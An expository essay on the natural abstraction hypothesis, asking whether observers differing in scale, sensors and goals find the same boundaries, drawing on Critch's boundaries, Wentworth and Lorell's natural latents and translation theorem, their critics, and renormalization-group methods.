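# Do different observers find the same boundaries? The effects of scale, sensors and goals

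## What it means for different observers to find the same boundary

A boundary is a division between an inside and an outside across which influence is limited or passes through few channels, such as skin or the wall of a house. People agree on most such divisions without discussing them: where a body stops, how many persons are in a room, which lump of matter counts as one object. A microscopist, a company with a customer database and an AI model that learns from molecular data might each divide the world differently because they observe different facts about it, but how differently is an open question. One hopeful answer is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Under this hypothesis, very different minds will arrive at much the same divisions because the world makes some of them useful to almost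 anybody.

### One household, three observers

Ruth and Tom have a ten-year-old daughter, Clara. Their bodies are made of human cells, with many microbes living on and in them. Ruth's own phone and Clara's share a contract, Ruth's work phone is on her employer's contract, and Tom's phone has its own. Each adult has a bank account, and they owe a bank the rest of a home loan they both signed.

A cell biologist would draw a boundary at the membrane of every cell. Tom's gut bacteria have membranes just as his own cells do, so membranes alone do not mark Tom off as one thing. The bank treats Ruth and Tom as a single borrower, and if one stops paying, the other owes the whole debt. Clara appears at most as a dependant on the application form. If the mobile network grouped phones by contract, it would put Clara's phone with one of her mother's, and her mother's other phone with those of several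 hundred colleagues.

None of these observers is mistaken, because their units suit their purposes. The biologist wants to know whether a cell will divide, the bank whether the money will be repaid, and the network operator where the next call will start. None of them uses the individual person as the basic unit, even though that is the obvious boundary they might all share.

### The vocabulary

An *abstraction* is a summary of a system that keeps the information needed for some predictions and drops the rest. The bank's credit file on Ruth and Tom, for example, records their incomes and missed payments but not what they eat for dinner. John Wentworth, the independent alignment researcher behind the hypothesis, gives a physical example in the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. A water bottle contains an astronomical number of particles, but its position and orientation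 can be described with about six numbers.

*Coarse-graining* means replacing many detailed states with fewer, less detailed ones. For example, the network might log every mast that Tom's phone connects to, then keep only a single line per day, such as "home overnight, city centre from nine to five". Coarse-graining often produces a good abstraction, but not always, because averaging the wrong things together removes information you need.

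A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that a model infers to explain what it observes. For example, nobody tells a phone network that four phones belong to one household, but an analyst's model can infer it because the phones spend their nights connected to the same mast. The inferred household then explains why all four turn up at the same beach in August. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses a die of unknown bias as its standard example. You see only the rolls, but if you knew the bias, the earlier rolls would not further help you predict the later ones.

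*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces your uncertainty about another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is your uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once you know Y. Suppose Ruth's phone and Tom's are each at home half the time. If they come and go independently, knowing whether one is home doesn't help you predict whether the other is, and the mutual information is zero. If they always come and go together, it is one bit, enough to settle whether the other phone is home. If they are both home or both away nine times out of ten, it is about 0.53 bits.

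A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. For the family's house, it would be everything that passes through the doors, windows, walls, pipes and cables. Someone with a complete record of these exchanges could learn nothing more about the street by looking into the kitchen.

### Boundaries as approximate causal separation

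Most of the alignment discussion of boundaries starts from Andrew Critch's description. Critch, an AI safety researcher, defines boundaries in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) as "the approximate causal separation of regions" in a physical space or an abstract one, such as cyberspace. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall, the separation between two social groups, the separate bank accounts of two companies, and a national border. Ruth and Tom's household has nearly every kind of boundary on that list, several of them nested.

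In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) uses "boundary" to mean a membrane in a generalised sense, rather than an arbitrary constraint or a social norm. Such a membrane "carves reality at the joints" in a way that is not entirely up to the living system it encloses. This is easy to accept for skin but harder for a national border, which holds largely because guards and courts enforce it, or for a yard's legal edge, which may run a metre away from the fence.

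A few months later, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch made the idea measurable. He divides the world into four parts:

- the viscera, V, which are the inside of the system;
- the active boundary, A, which the inside mainly controls (Clara's muscles and voice);
- the passive boundary, P, which the outside mainly controls (her eyes, ears and skin);
- the environment, E, which is everything else.

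The inward leak, or infiltration, is then I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P), where the prime marks the next moment in time. It measures how many bits of information the present environment gives you about Clara's next inner state and action, beyond what her present inner state and boundary already give you. Exfiltration measures outward leaks in the same way. An X-ray machine causes both, because radiation reaches her cells without going through her senses, and a picture of her bones appears on a screen without her having done anything. The separation is perfect when both measures are zero, but Critch expects real cases to be approximate.

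For living systems, he adds the condition that the inside and its boundary together make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going. Clara meets this condition but her parents' loan does not, although a bank account is still a boundary in his looser sense.

Critch argues that boundaries have a meaning different parties can check, because mutual information and causation aren't specific to any one party. That seems right, although researchers dispute whether a Markov blanket is the right model of an agent at all. But the formula scores a division that somebody has already proposed. Clara's skin, the membrane of one of her liver cells and the walls of the house could all score well at once, so two observers who agreed on every score might still use different boundaries.

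### How observers differ, and how far they can agree

Observers can differ in *scale*, meaning the size and duration of the smallest differences they register and the distances over which they predict. The biologist works in micrometres and minutes, while the bank works in monthly payments over twenty-five years.

They can differ in *sensors*. The bank receives payments, the network receives radio signals, and neither has a microscope. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Wentworth for AXRP, gave the example of a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rate of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that the abstractions you get depend on the direction in which you follow the information. Two listeners at the same distance from the house, each receiving a different antenna's signal, would learn quite different things about it.

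Observers can also differ in their *goals*, even with identical data. A bank's fraud team and its insurance salespeople read the same transactions, but the fraud team would group them by card, because a thief steals one card, while the salespeople would group them by household, because a home policy covers a family. Wentworth similarly points out that whales go best with fish for someone interested in body shape, and with mammals for someone interested in metabolism or genes.

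In real cases, observers usually differ in scale, sensors and goals all at once. The bank and the biologist differ in all three, so we can't tell which difference is responsible just from their using different units. A fair test would vary one and hold the other two constant.

"Finding the same boundary" is ambiguous too. In the weakest sense, two observers find the same boundary if both *can represent* it. The bank can represent Clara because her name and date of birth fit on a form.

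Two observers agree in a stronger sense if each can translate the other's boundary into its own terms. Wentworth and Lorell make this precise with two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observable things but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent translates if the value of Bob's determines the value of hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove which latents, which they call natural latents, are guaranteed to translate. The guarantee requires that the agents agree on the probabilities of the observables and on some way of splitting them into parts, and that each agent's latent account for all the dependence between those parts. The bank and the network do not meet these conditions as they stand, because the bank's records cover payments and the network's cover masts. Somebody would first have to link the two sets of records.

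Translation can also work in only one direction. A full description of Clara's cells determines her temperature, but very little about her cells can be worked out from her temperature. Even people can fail to translate each other's concepts. A commenter under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a reference island and following its bearing against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, which is unlikely because the navigators sometimes made it up.

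Agreement is strongest when both observers *privilege* the boundary, meaning they use it by default when they predict and act. The bank and Clara's parents don't agree in this sense. The bank can represent Clara and could match its record to the girl her parents know, but it still organizes its lending by borrower.

### What the hypothesis claims

Many disputes about natural abstractions come from confusing these strengths. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth proposes that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away can be summarized much more briefly than the full system, and that these summaries are the objects and concepts people ordinarily use. He also proposes that a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same ones.

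One reader replied that the strong form of this is pretty much false, because languages, cultures and academic fields all come up with different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical. The reader suggested separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis" (good summaries exist) from a "unique" one (there is a single natural set, and everyone ends up with it). Wentworth, answering other commenters in the same discussion, granted that needs and values affect which abstractions a mind picks up. People on a tropical island may never use the concept of snow, and an alien indifferent to everything on the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree. But he thinks values don't affect which abstractions are available to pick from. He expects these to be roughly discrete, with no abstraction that is almost but not quite *tree*.

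The reader's evidence and Wentworth's remarks are largely compatible, because the evidence is about which abstractions people favor and the remarks are about what people could represent and translate.

Another commenter disputed whether concepts are discrete, and thought they should shift smoothly with small changes in a mind's values, training or senses, as a compressed image does with small changes in the compression method. Wentworth replied with the example of points scattered in six clumps. Different algorithms might find six clusters, or three, or two, with slightly different edges, but there would be no continuous range of answers in between. This is a good reply to the worry about smoothness, but it makes the number of clusters depend on the algorithm. That is a concession, because the choice between cells, persons and households looks a lot like the choice between six, three and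 two clusters. Wentworth's later wording in *The Pragmascope Idea* also allows for such differences, since it has minds converge on using *subsets* of the available summaries.

There are four views on how much boundaries can differ between observers. The first is that the physical world fixes the boundaries and competent observers will find them. The second is that boundaries are real but each belongs to a particular scale, so observers at different scales rightly find different ones. The third emphasizes sensors, which determine which boundaries an observer can detect. The fourth emphasizes goals, which determine which of those boundaries are worth drawing.

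### Why AI safety researchers care

For Critch, whether AI causes human extinction depends very much on whether certain boundaries hold, starting with those of the human body and mind. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) turns this idea into a plan. Chris Lakin suggested to davidad, the online name of David Dalrymple, who was running a British government programme on safe AI, that the plan was to locate the important boundaries in the world, chiefly those around humans, and then protect them. Davidad agreed that this would deliver a lot of what "safety" ought to mean, though not all of it. Clean air and water would need separate rules, and so would consent, because otherwise an overzealous protector would stop surgeons from cutting through the skin. The results also depend on which boundary the system guards. In *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, davidad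 remarks that the system could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer, which happens inside the Markov blanket.

All of this assumes that the AI can find the people. Davidad considered either building the concept of a boundary into the AI's basic vocabulary or adding it later as a layer of interpretation. He also imagined an AI that modelled people's insides so well that it more naturally saw them as "NPCs", the scripted background characters of a video game. Boundaries might then still pick humans out as players. Such an AI would represent people well without giving them special status, and its designers would have to add that status. One commenter on the exchange doubted that facts about the world determine the boundary in every case, since property lines vary with local law and it is not obvious when a baby gets a boundary of its own.

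Davidad's original plan assumed a world that coordinates to make everyone use AI safely. According to *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview by The Cognitive Revolution, he now thinks that premise no longer holds. He has become more hopeful about AI values in general. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a January 2026 dialogue with Vals, he expects independent minds to discover and broadly agree on principles such as non-coercion. He does not expect them all to agree on "one human, one vote", because identifying individuals in general is hard.

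## The case that the physical world fixes the boundaries

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have worked out the fullest argument that the physical world fixes the boundaries. They start by observing that most information about any part of the world disappears over a short distance or a short time, whoever is watching. Every observer who wants to predict anything further away therefore has to use the same small amount of information that remains.

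### Why nobody can keep track of a gas

John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, a yearly update on his research, describes molecules bouncing around in a closed box. Each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so even a tiny error soon grows until the observer has no idea where a given molecule is heading. The observer can still know the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, because collisions don't change them. Once the information about velocities is lost, no observer, whether human, alien or superintelligence, can make better predictions than the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution gives. This is a standard formula for how molecular speeds spread out at a given temperature.

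In ordinary air, each collision multiplies a small error in a molecule's direction by roughly 180. The error shifts the point where the molecule strikes the next one, and the shift grows with the length of the flight. The point of impact then determines which way the molecule bounces. The multiplier is roughly the distance a molecule flies between collisions, about 68 nanometres, divided by its diameter, about 0.37 nanometres.

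Suppose the error starts at one part in 10³⁰, far beyond any real instrument. It fills the whole range of directions once 180ⁿ reaches 10³⁰, where n is the number of collisions:

n = 30 / log₁₀(180) ≈ 13.3

So the observer has lost track of the molecule's direction by the fourteenth collision, about two billionths of a second after the start. The factor of 180 is approximate, but doubling it would only reduce the number of collisions from 14 to 12.

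Better instruments barely help either, because the error grows exponentially. An observer who improved the first measurement by another factor of 10³⁰ would keep track for 27 collisions, an extra two billionths of a second. The argument therefore applies to superhuman observers as well as to people.

Wentworth calls this a "territory-first" argument because it is mostly about the gas and hardly about the mind studying it. But a gas that has settled down in a closed box is the easiest case. If somebody opens a door, warm air drifts across the room for minutes, and a good forecaster would track the drift as well as the total energy. Critics who think observers choose their own coarse-graining point out that even for a gas, the useful summaries depend on how far ahead you want to predict.

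### What survives over a long distance

Wentworth extends the argument beyond gases in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is a single yes or no, and each player gets it wrong one time in ten. The first listener receives about 0.53 bits of information about the original. The tenth is right only about 55% of the time and receives less than a hundredth of a bit. Over a long enough line, a message gets through only if nearly every player passes it on almost perfectly.

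In a physical system, layers of matter take the place of the players. Heat from a toaster reaches a thermometer across the kitchen through many layers of air, and each layer is a Markov blanket around the toaster and all the layers inside it. Let M₀ be the state of the toaster and M₁, M₂ and so on the states of the layers. Since each layer gets its information about the toaster from the layer before, the mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) can't rise as n grows. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off.

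Once it has levelled off, each layer contains as much information about the toaster as the one before. Wentworth proves that this can happen only if some quantity that you could compute from one layer exactly equals a quantity that you could compute from the next:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

He calls this a *deterministic constraint*, and it contains all the information about M₀ that remains in the distant layers. For the closed box of gas, the layers are successive moments in time, and the constraints are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

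Exact equality sounds too strict for everyday objects, but Wentworth describes a "big loophole". Suppose you cut two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, throw the first away, then do the same with each new piece, and so on. If each cut is typically off by a millimetre, a typical piece after 20 rounds is off by about 4.5 millimetres. But by then there are about a million pieces, and their average is off by only about one millimetre, however many more rounds you do. Many ordinary facts may survive this way, because they leave a large number of imperfect traces that together preserve what no single trace does.

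Wentworth concludes that all the natural abstractions in an environment fit into one "global ontology", an inventory of what exists, and that each agent's concepts are estimates of some part of it.

The theorem itself supports much less. A commenter on the post gave what they called an "uncharitable summary": you don't need to keep everything about a late layer to predict the first one, and you can't go on losing information forever. That seems a fair account of what Wentworth proved. The commenter also noticed that the theorem is unexpectedly about summarizing the distant air to learn about the toaster, whereas an ordinary abstraction summarizes the toaster to predict distant things. The theorem gives no general method for finding the quantities that survive.

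### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's later work drops the long line of layers and looks at two or more parts of a system, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* over those parts if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]. Once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). You can work out Λ from either part alone.

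Mediation ensures that Λ includes all the information the parts share, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else. For two well-separated chunks of a gas in a fixed container, the temperature very nearly satisfies both conditions. You can measure it in either chunk, and once you know it, knowing the state of the molecules in one chunk is almost no help in predicting the state of those in the other.

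A latent can also satisfy only one of the conditions. A complete record of every molecule in the left-hand chunk mediates, because nothing in the right-hand chunk could add to it. But it isn't redundant, since you couldn't reconstruct it from the right-hand chunk. Wentworth and Lorell give an example of the opposite case in an earlier post on the mathematics. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is redundant, because you could work it out from either chunk, but it doesn't mediate, because the exact temperature still links the two chunks.

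*A visual guide to natural latents* explains the idea with a field of tulips and sunflowers. Colour helps you predict height across the whole field, because the sunflowers are yellow and tall while the tulips are red and short, but it doesn't help within either species. Species therefore mediates between colour and height, and you can tell the species from either one. Two people might use slightly different cut-offs and names, but they could still match up their categories. According to the guide, species is natural only relative to this dataset. If somebody painted all the world's tulips blue, everyone would have to revise their model. This fits the view well, because the concept would change in response to a physical change in the flowers.

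Temperature and species are variables, though, not lines around things. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner's *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a summary and critique of the research, describes an example of Wentworth's that shows how a variable can help locate a boundary. You can estimate how fast a gear is rotating from any small patch of it, using the average velocity of the atoms there and their distance from the axle, but not from a patch of the table underneath. The edge of the gear is then where patches stop sharing a rotation. Wentworth reports that the same approach can, to some extent, split a description of an electronic circuit into its separate wires and transistors.

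Shared movement should also pick out a human body. When Tom walks to work, all his parts cross the city together and the pavement stays behind. His gut bacteria go with him, so a boundary based on shared movement includes them. Almost any sample of his own tissue contains his genome, but the bacteria don't, so a boundary based on the shared genome leaves them out. Both boundaries reflect physical facts that any observer could check, but an observer who wants a single answer to where Tom ends still has to choose between them.

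### The translation theorem

In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell use these two conditions to determine when Alice's latent, Λᴬ, can always be translated from Bob's, Λᴮ. As before, Alice and Bob agree on the parts X₁ and X₂ and on their probabilities, but may disagree about anything else. Each agent's latent mediates between the parts. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

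The reason is fairly simple. Suppose Alice's latent is natural, but knowing Bob's latent still leaves some doubt about hers. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything you compute from X₁ is independent of anything you compute from X₂. But you can compute Alice's latent from either. It would have to be independent of itself, which is possible only if it has no uncertainty left. In symbols:

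H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) = I(f₁(X₁); f₂(X₂) | Λᴮ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λᴮ) = 0

No condition weaker than redundancy would work, because Bob could pick a clumsy latent, such as all of X₁. This mediates trivially, since once all of X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. He could also pick all of X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of every latent Bob could pick, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means.

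The guarantee runs in one direction, as it did for Clara's cells and her temperature. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

Real systems satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for that. If Bob's latent mediates to within ε_med bits, and each part determines Alice's latent to within ε_red bits, then:

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, so the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, so two observers in Carol's position would agree about most coins and disagree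 mainly about these.

None of this proves that minds will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect them to for two reasons. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so it should suit a mind with limited memory or bandwidth. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from each part alone, which should help a mind that can't rely on any single input. Both reasons are plausible, but they are informal arguments about what learning tends to produce.

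### A coin with two possible biases

A simpler coin example shows how much depends on the choice of parts. Suppose a coin's probability of heads, Λ, is either 0.2 or 0.8, with both equally likely at the start. The flips are independent once you know Λ, so mediation holds exactly however you group them into parts, but redundancy depends on the grouping.

If each part is a single flip, guessing a bias of 0.8 after heads and 0.2 after tails is right only 80% of the time. If each part is a chunk of 100 flips, guessing from the majority is almost always right. The last column of the table gives the theorem's limit on how uncertain Alice could be about the bias if she knew only Bob's latent.

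| Flips in each part | Wrong guesses from one part | Uncertainty left by one part | Limit on translation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 10 | about 1 in 50 | 0.065 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 100 | about 1 in 75 billion | less than 10⁻¹⁰ bits | about 10⁻¹⁰ bits |

With single flips, the guarantee rules nothing out, because its limit of 1.44 bits is more than the one bit of initial uncertainty about the bias. With chunks of 100 flips, any latent that accounts for the connection between the chunks must almost determine the bias. Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two chunks of 500, because their error bounds get worse as the number of parts increases.

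The example supports the view that the world fixes the answer, because anyone who collects enough flips will settle on the same bias. Chunks of 100, 200 or 5,000 flips would all work, so observers don't need to coordinate closely. But an observer who only compared one flip with one other would have no good natural latent to find, even though the coin was the same, so whether a variable counts as natural depends partly on how much of the world each part includes.

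This coin also has only two possible biases, which makes exact agreement easy. Many useful latents vary continuously, and you can't learn their exact value from any one part. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell, gives the example of a temperature that affects both whether your mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples. If you know the temperature, looking at the mirror doesn't help you predict whether you have goose pimples. You also learn almost nothing more about the temperature by checking your skin after you have seen the mirror, but you can't work out what the temperature is from either one.

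Wentworth and Lorell call this a *stochastic* natural latent, as opposed to a *deterministic* one, whose exact value can be worked out from each part. They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors of comparable size. In this example, the deterministic latent would be whether the temperature is above or below the point at which the mirror fogs. Another commenter pointed out that the example works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperature.

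The proof in that post contained an invalid step. In August 2026, Lorell published a new one, written with the help of AI models and checked by computer. It shows that the deterministic latent's errors add up to at most 1,771 times those of the stochastic one, and further proofs have since reduced that factor to 96. If the stochastic latent's errors total 0.001 bits, some deterministic latent must have errors totaling less than 0.1 bits. This makes the theory apply much more widely, but the information two observers are sure to share may be coarser than the variable they started with, so they can agree about whether it is cold enough for fog without agreeing on the temperature.

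### What the theorem takes as given

The theorem assumes that observers share the same observables, so it doesn't apply to the bank and the phone network until somebody links their records. Wentworth's replies to the objections about sensors and goals are best discussed with those views.

Agreement on predictions is harder to assume, because a superhuman learner would presumably predict many things better than people do. Wentworth and Lorell respond that general relativity had to agree with Newton's theory of gravity wherever Newton's predictions were already right. Similarly, if an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory explains everything that connects them, then any natural latent over those parts carries over to the new theory.

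This applies to persons and bodies. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions of the left and right halves of Clara's body. People predict very well that the two halves will be in the same place. Suppose a learner models the world molecule by molecule, makes the same predictions about the two halves, and has latents that account for the connection between them. Those latents must determine, at least approximately, where Clara is, however strange the model looks.

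But this is only agreement by translation. The learner needn't single out Clara's body over her cells, her household or anything else that its latents determine. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but it might be impossible to find or use in practice. Chan and colleagues point out that information theory doesn't account for how much computation a task takes. A scrambled message can contain exactly the same information as the original, even if nobody could feasibly unscramble it.

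The argument depends most on the last assumption, that Alice and Bob divide the observables into the same parts. Chan and colleagues describe two particles that are always both on the left or both on the right. Suppose, for example, that each is about ten centimetres to the same side of a central mark, and that each jitters independently by about a centimetre. If the parts are the positions of the two particles, "left or right" is a natural latent, because you can learn it from either particle, and once you know it, the jitter of one gives you no information about the other.

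A physicist could also describe the same system by the midpoint between the particles and the distance between them. Whether the pair is on the left or the right can still be determined from the midpoint, but not from the distance. If the jitter is normally distributed, the midpoint and the distance share no information, so there is nothing for a latent to summarize. The new description therefore has no natural latent, even though the particles are unchanged.

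Physicists use both descriptions, and Chan and colleagues don't think there is a good theory of which is right. An obvious reply is to divide the world by place, because physical influences travel from each place to its neighbours. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, although their proofs don't require it. Dividing by place seems reasonable for gears and bodies, but it helps less with the household's joint loan, which has no obvious location, or with a learner whose data is a table of transactions.

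### How much of the hypothesis has support

Chan and colleagues agree that the world has good, compact summaries, but they object that the theorems of the time didn't support most of what Wentworth wanted to conclude. Nobody had yet proved that different minds converge on the same abstractions, that those abstractions are roughly discrete, or that the summaries of what matters far away are small.

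Wentworth described the claim about small summaries as "basically proven", but admitted he had not yet addressed their size. Chan and colleagues reply that the whole point of the claim was that the summaries are small.

The gear shows why discreteness is hard to prove. You can estimate both its temperature and its rotation speed from any patch, so you can also estimate any mixture of the two, such as the temperature plus three times the speed. These mixtures are all redundant, but nobody uses them as concepts. The 2025 theorem doesn't remove the difficulty, because a suitable pair of mixtures contains the same information as the temperature and the speed, and the theorem treats the two pairs as equivalent. In *The Plan*, Wentworth lists this among the open problems and says that natural latents specify what information a model has to pass around, but put far fewer constraints on how to represent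 it.

Chan and colleagues also object that theorems about infinite distance don't describe the abstractions people use. Taken literally, a theory of what survives at infinite distance would leave out almost everything people have words for. The rotation of a gear, for example, matters to somebody a few feet away but is lost in noise in another galaxy.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published a critical review in the same month. He had once hoped to develop a similar theory. After long discussions with Wentworth, he concluded that a key theorem worked only for infinitely many variables and implied nothing useful about finite cases. The theorem therefore didn't help explain a concept such as "window", because the number of windows is finite.

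Wentworth replied that they had held their discussions when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak, and that he had "definitely underestimated" how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations. He doubted that this fully explained why the two of them saw the work so differently. The later theory of natural latents handles approximation much better. Wentworth and Lorell describe this as a major piece that had been missing, and in the coin example the error bounds can be useful with as few as two chunks of ten flips.

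The lack of experiments is harder to excuse. Wentworth says the hypothesis is mainly an empirical claim, and in 2021 he repeatedly seemed to expect experiments soon. There had been no major tests when Chan and colleagues wrote their critique almost two years after he announced the project. They thought researchers who study the inside of neural networks were already making more progress on whether different systems learn the same concepts. One of the three stood by the criticisms in a later retrospective. The same author recalled that they and Wentworth hadn't seemed to disagree much in their exchange of comments, although his writing about the research was far more optimistic than their views.

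Soares raised a doubt that better error bounds wouldn't settle. He guessed that a definition loose enough to include things like windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that which ones a mind pays attention to would depend heavily on its design, training and objectives. Tom's two boundaries, one with his gut bacteria and one without, are a small example. The theorem could show that both boundaries translate from one observer to another, but it gives no reason to prefer either.

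## The case that boundaries are real but belong to a scale

If boundaries belong to a scale, which of Tom's boundaries is right may have no general answer. Several are real, and which one matters depends on the distance to the things you want to predict. The best support for this view comes from the renormalization group, a method physicists use to work out which facts about a system still matter as distances grow.

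### Group, average, rescale, repeat

The usual example is a magnet. Picture a flat grid of atoms, each of which is itself a tiny magnet, or *spin*, that points up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to line up, while heat keeps knocking them out of line. The method has four steps:

1. Group the spins into blocks, for example two by two.
2. Average over the detail inside the blocks. Each block becomes a single spin, which might point the way most of its four spins did, and you work out how strongly the new spins pull on one another.
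3. Rescale the picture, so that neighbouring blocks are as far apart as neighbouring atoms were before.
4. Repeat with the new spins.

After ten rounds, each spin stands for about a million atoms. Because of the rescaling, the grid looks the same every time, and the only things that change are the strengths of the pulls, which physicists call *couplings*.

The one-dimensional version, the Ising chain, is simple enough to work out by hand. Each spin s is +1 or −1, and the probability of any arrangement is proportional to e raised to the power K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …). The coupling K is the strength of the pull between neighbours divided by the temperature. Neighbours agree half the time if K is 0, as coin flips would, and 88% of the time if K is 1.

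The easiest way to coarse-grain the chain is to remove every second spin. Suppose you remove s₂, which sits between s₁ and s₃. Adding up the weights for its two possible values gives:

e^(K(s₁ + s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁ + s₃))

This equals 2 cosh(2K) if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they disagree. Agreement is therefore more likely than disagreement by a factor of cosh(2K). If s₁ and s₃ were direct neighbours with some new coupling K′, the factor would be e^(2K′). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

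tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

The shorter chain has exactly the same form as the original, so you can repeat the step as often as you like. Starting from K = 1:

| Rounds | Coupling K | Distance between neighbours, in original spins | Neighbours agree | Information one gives about the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 1 | 0.66 | 2 | 79% | 0.26 bits |
| 2 | 0.35 | 4 | 67% | 0.083 bits |
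| 3 | 0.11 | 8 | 56% | 0.009 bits |
| 4 | 0.01 | 16 | 51% | 0.0001 bits |

This is the same as the whispering game, where one mistake in ten corresponds to a K of about 1.1. A stronger coupling only delays the loss. If K starts at 3, neighbours disagree about once in 400 times, but spins 1,024 places apart agree barely more often than two coin tosses would.

### What grows, what shrinks and what stays the same

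A coupling K of zero is a *fixed point*, because another round of coarse-graining leaves it at zero. Infinite K, where all the spins agree, is also a fixed point, but an unstable one. If neighbours disagree very rarely, removing every second spin roughly doubles the rate of disagreement, and the next round doubles it again.

Physicists call a variable *relevant* if it grows under coarse-graining, as the rate of disagreement does here, *irrelevant* if it shrinks, and *marginal* if it stays about the same. The words are misleading, because an irrelevant variable can still control everything that happens nearby. Near K = 0, for example, the coupling is irrelevant because each round roughly squares it, but it is still the only thing that connects one spin to the next. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using these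 methods to study neural networks, and stress that relevance always depends on the scale at which you observe a system or intervene in it.

A two-dimensional magnet has another fixed point in between, at its critical temperature. Above that temperature, the grid looks more disordered with every round, and below it, the grid looks more ordered. At exactly the critical temperature, it looks equally disordered at every scale.

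Many different systems flow to the same fixed point, because the differences between them are irrelevant variables. This is called *universality*. As a liquid approaches its critical temperature, for example, the difference in density between the liquid and its vapour shrinks towards zero. The magnetization of certain magnets shrinks according to the same power law, although the liquid consists of moving molecules and the magnet of atoms fixed in a crystal. Physicists can predict both systems at large scales with the same *effective theory*, which includes only the variables that still matter at that scale.

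Universality supports the hope that different minds will agree, because two observers could start with quite different ideas about what happens at small scales and still arrive at the same large-scale theory. But it also means that the large-scale theory contains almost no information about the small scales, so an observer who had only that theory couldn't work out what the system was made of.

### Which summary says most about distant things

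Taking a majority vote and removing every second spin are both ways to coarse-grain, but we don't yet have a way to choose between them. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed that the best summary of a block is the one with the most information about distant parts of the system.

They divide the system into a block V, a buffer around it, and the environment E beyond the buffer. They look for the summary H that maximizes the mutual information I(H;E). Without the buffer, the best summary might mostly describe spins just across the edge of the block.

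Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained a neural network to find these summaries from samples of a system, without telling it anything about the physics. For two-by-two blocks of a flat magnet, the network gave all four spins equal weight, which is the averaging rule physicists had used for decades. On the one-dimensional chain, the same criterion favours keeping one spin and dropping its neighbour.

A harder test used a grid covered with dominoes so that each point belonged to exactly one of them. The network found by itself the right large-scale variables, which physicists had already worked out using difficult mathematics. These variables resemble electric fields more than dominoes, and they describe which way the whole pattern leans.

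Koch-Janusz and Ringel had also added pairs of extra spins to the grid. The two spins in a pair strongly tended to agree, but they had no connection to the dominoes or to any other pair. The network gave them no weight, even though they formed a very regular pattern. I think this is the most useful result here for the question of boundaries, because each pair is about as clear as an object can be, yet an observer interested only in distant things would have no reason to notice it.

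Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, explain why the criterion works. A summary H can't carry more information about the environment E than the whole block V does, so I(H;E) is at most I(V;E). They prove that if a summary reaches this limit in a chain with short-range interactions, the distant parts of the chain to its left and right are independent given the summary. This is the mediation condition for a natural latent. The coarse-grained spins then interact over no greater a range than the original ones, so the new theory is no more complicated in that respect. A single spin usually can't hold all the information, but in the examples they worked out, summaries that captured more of it gave simpler theories.

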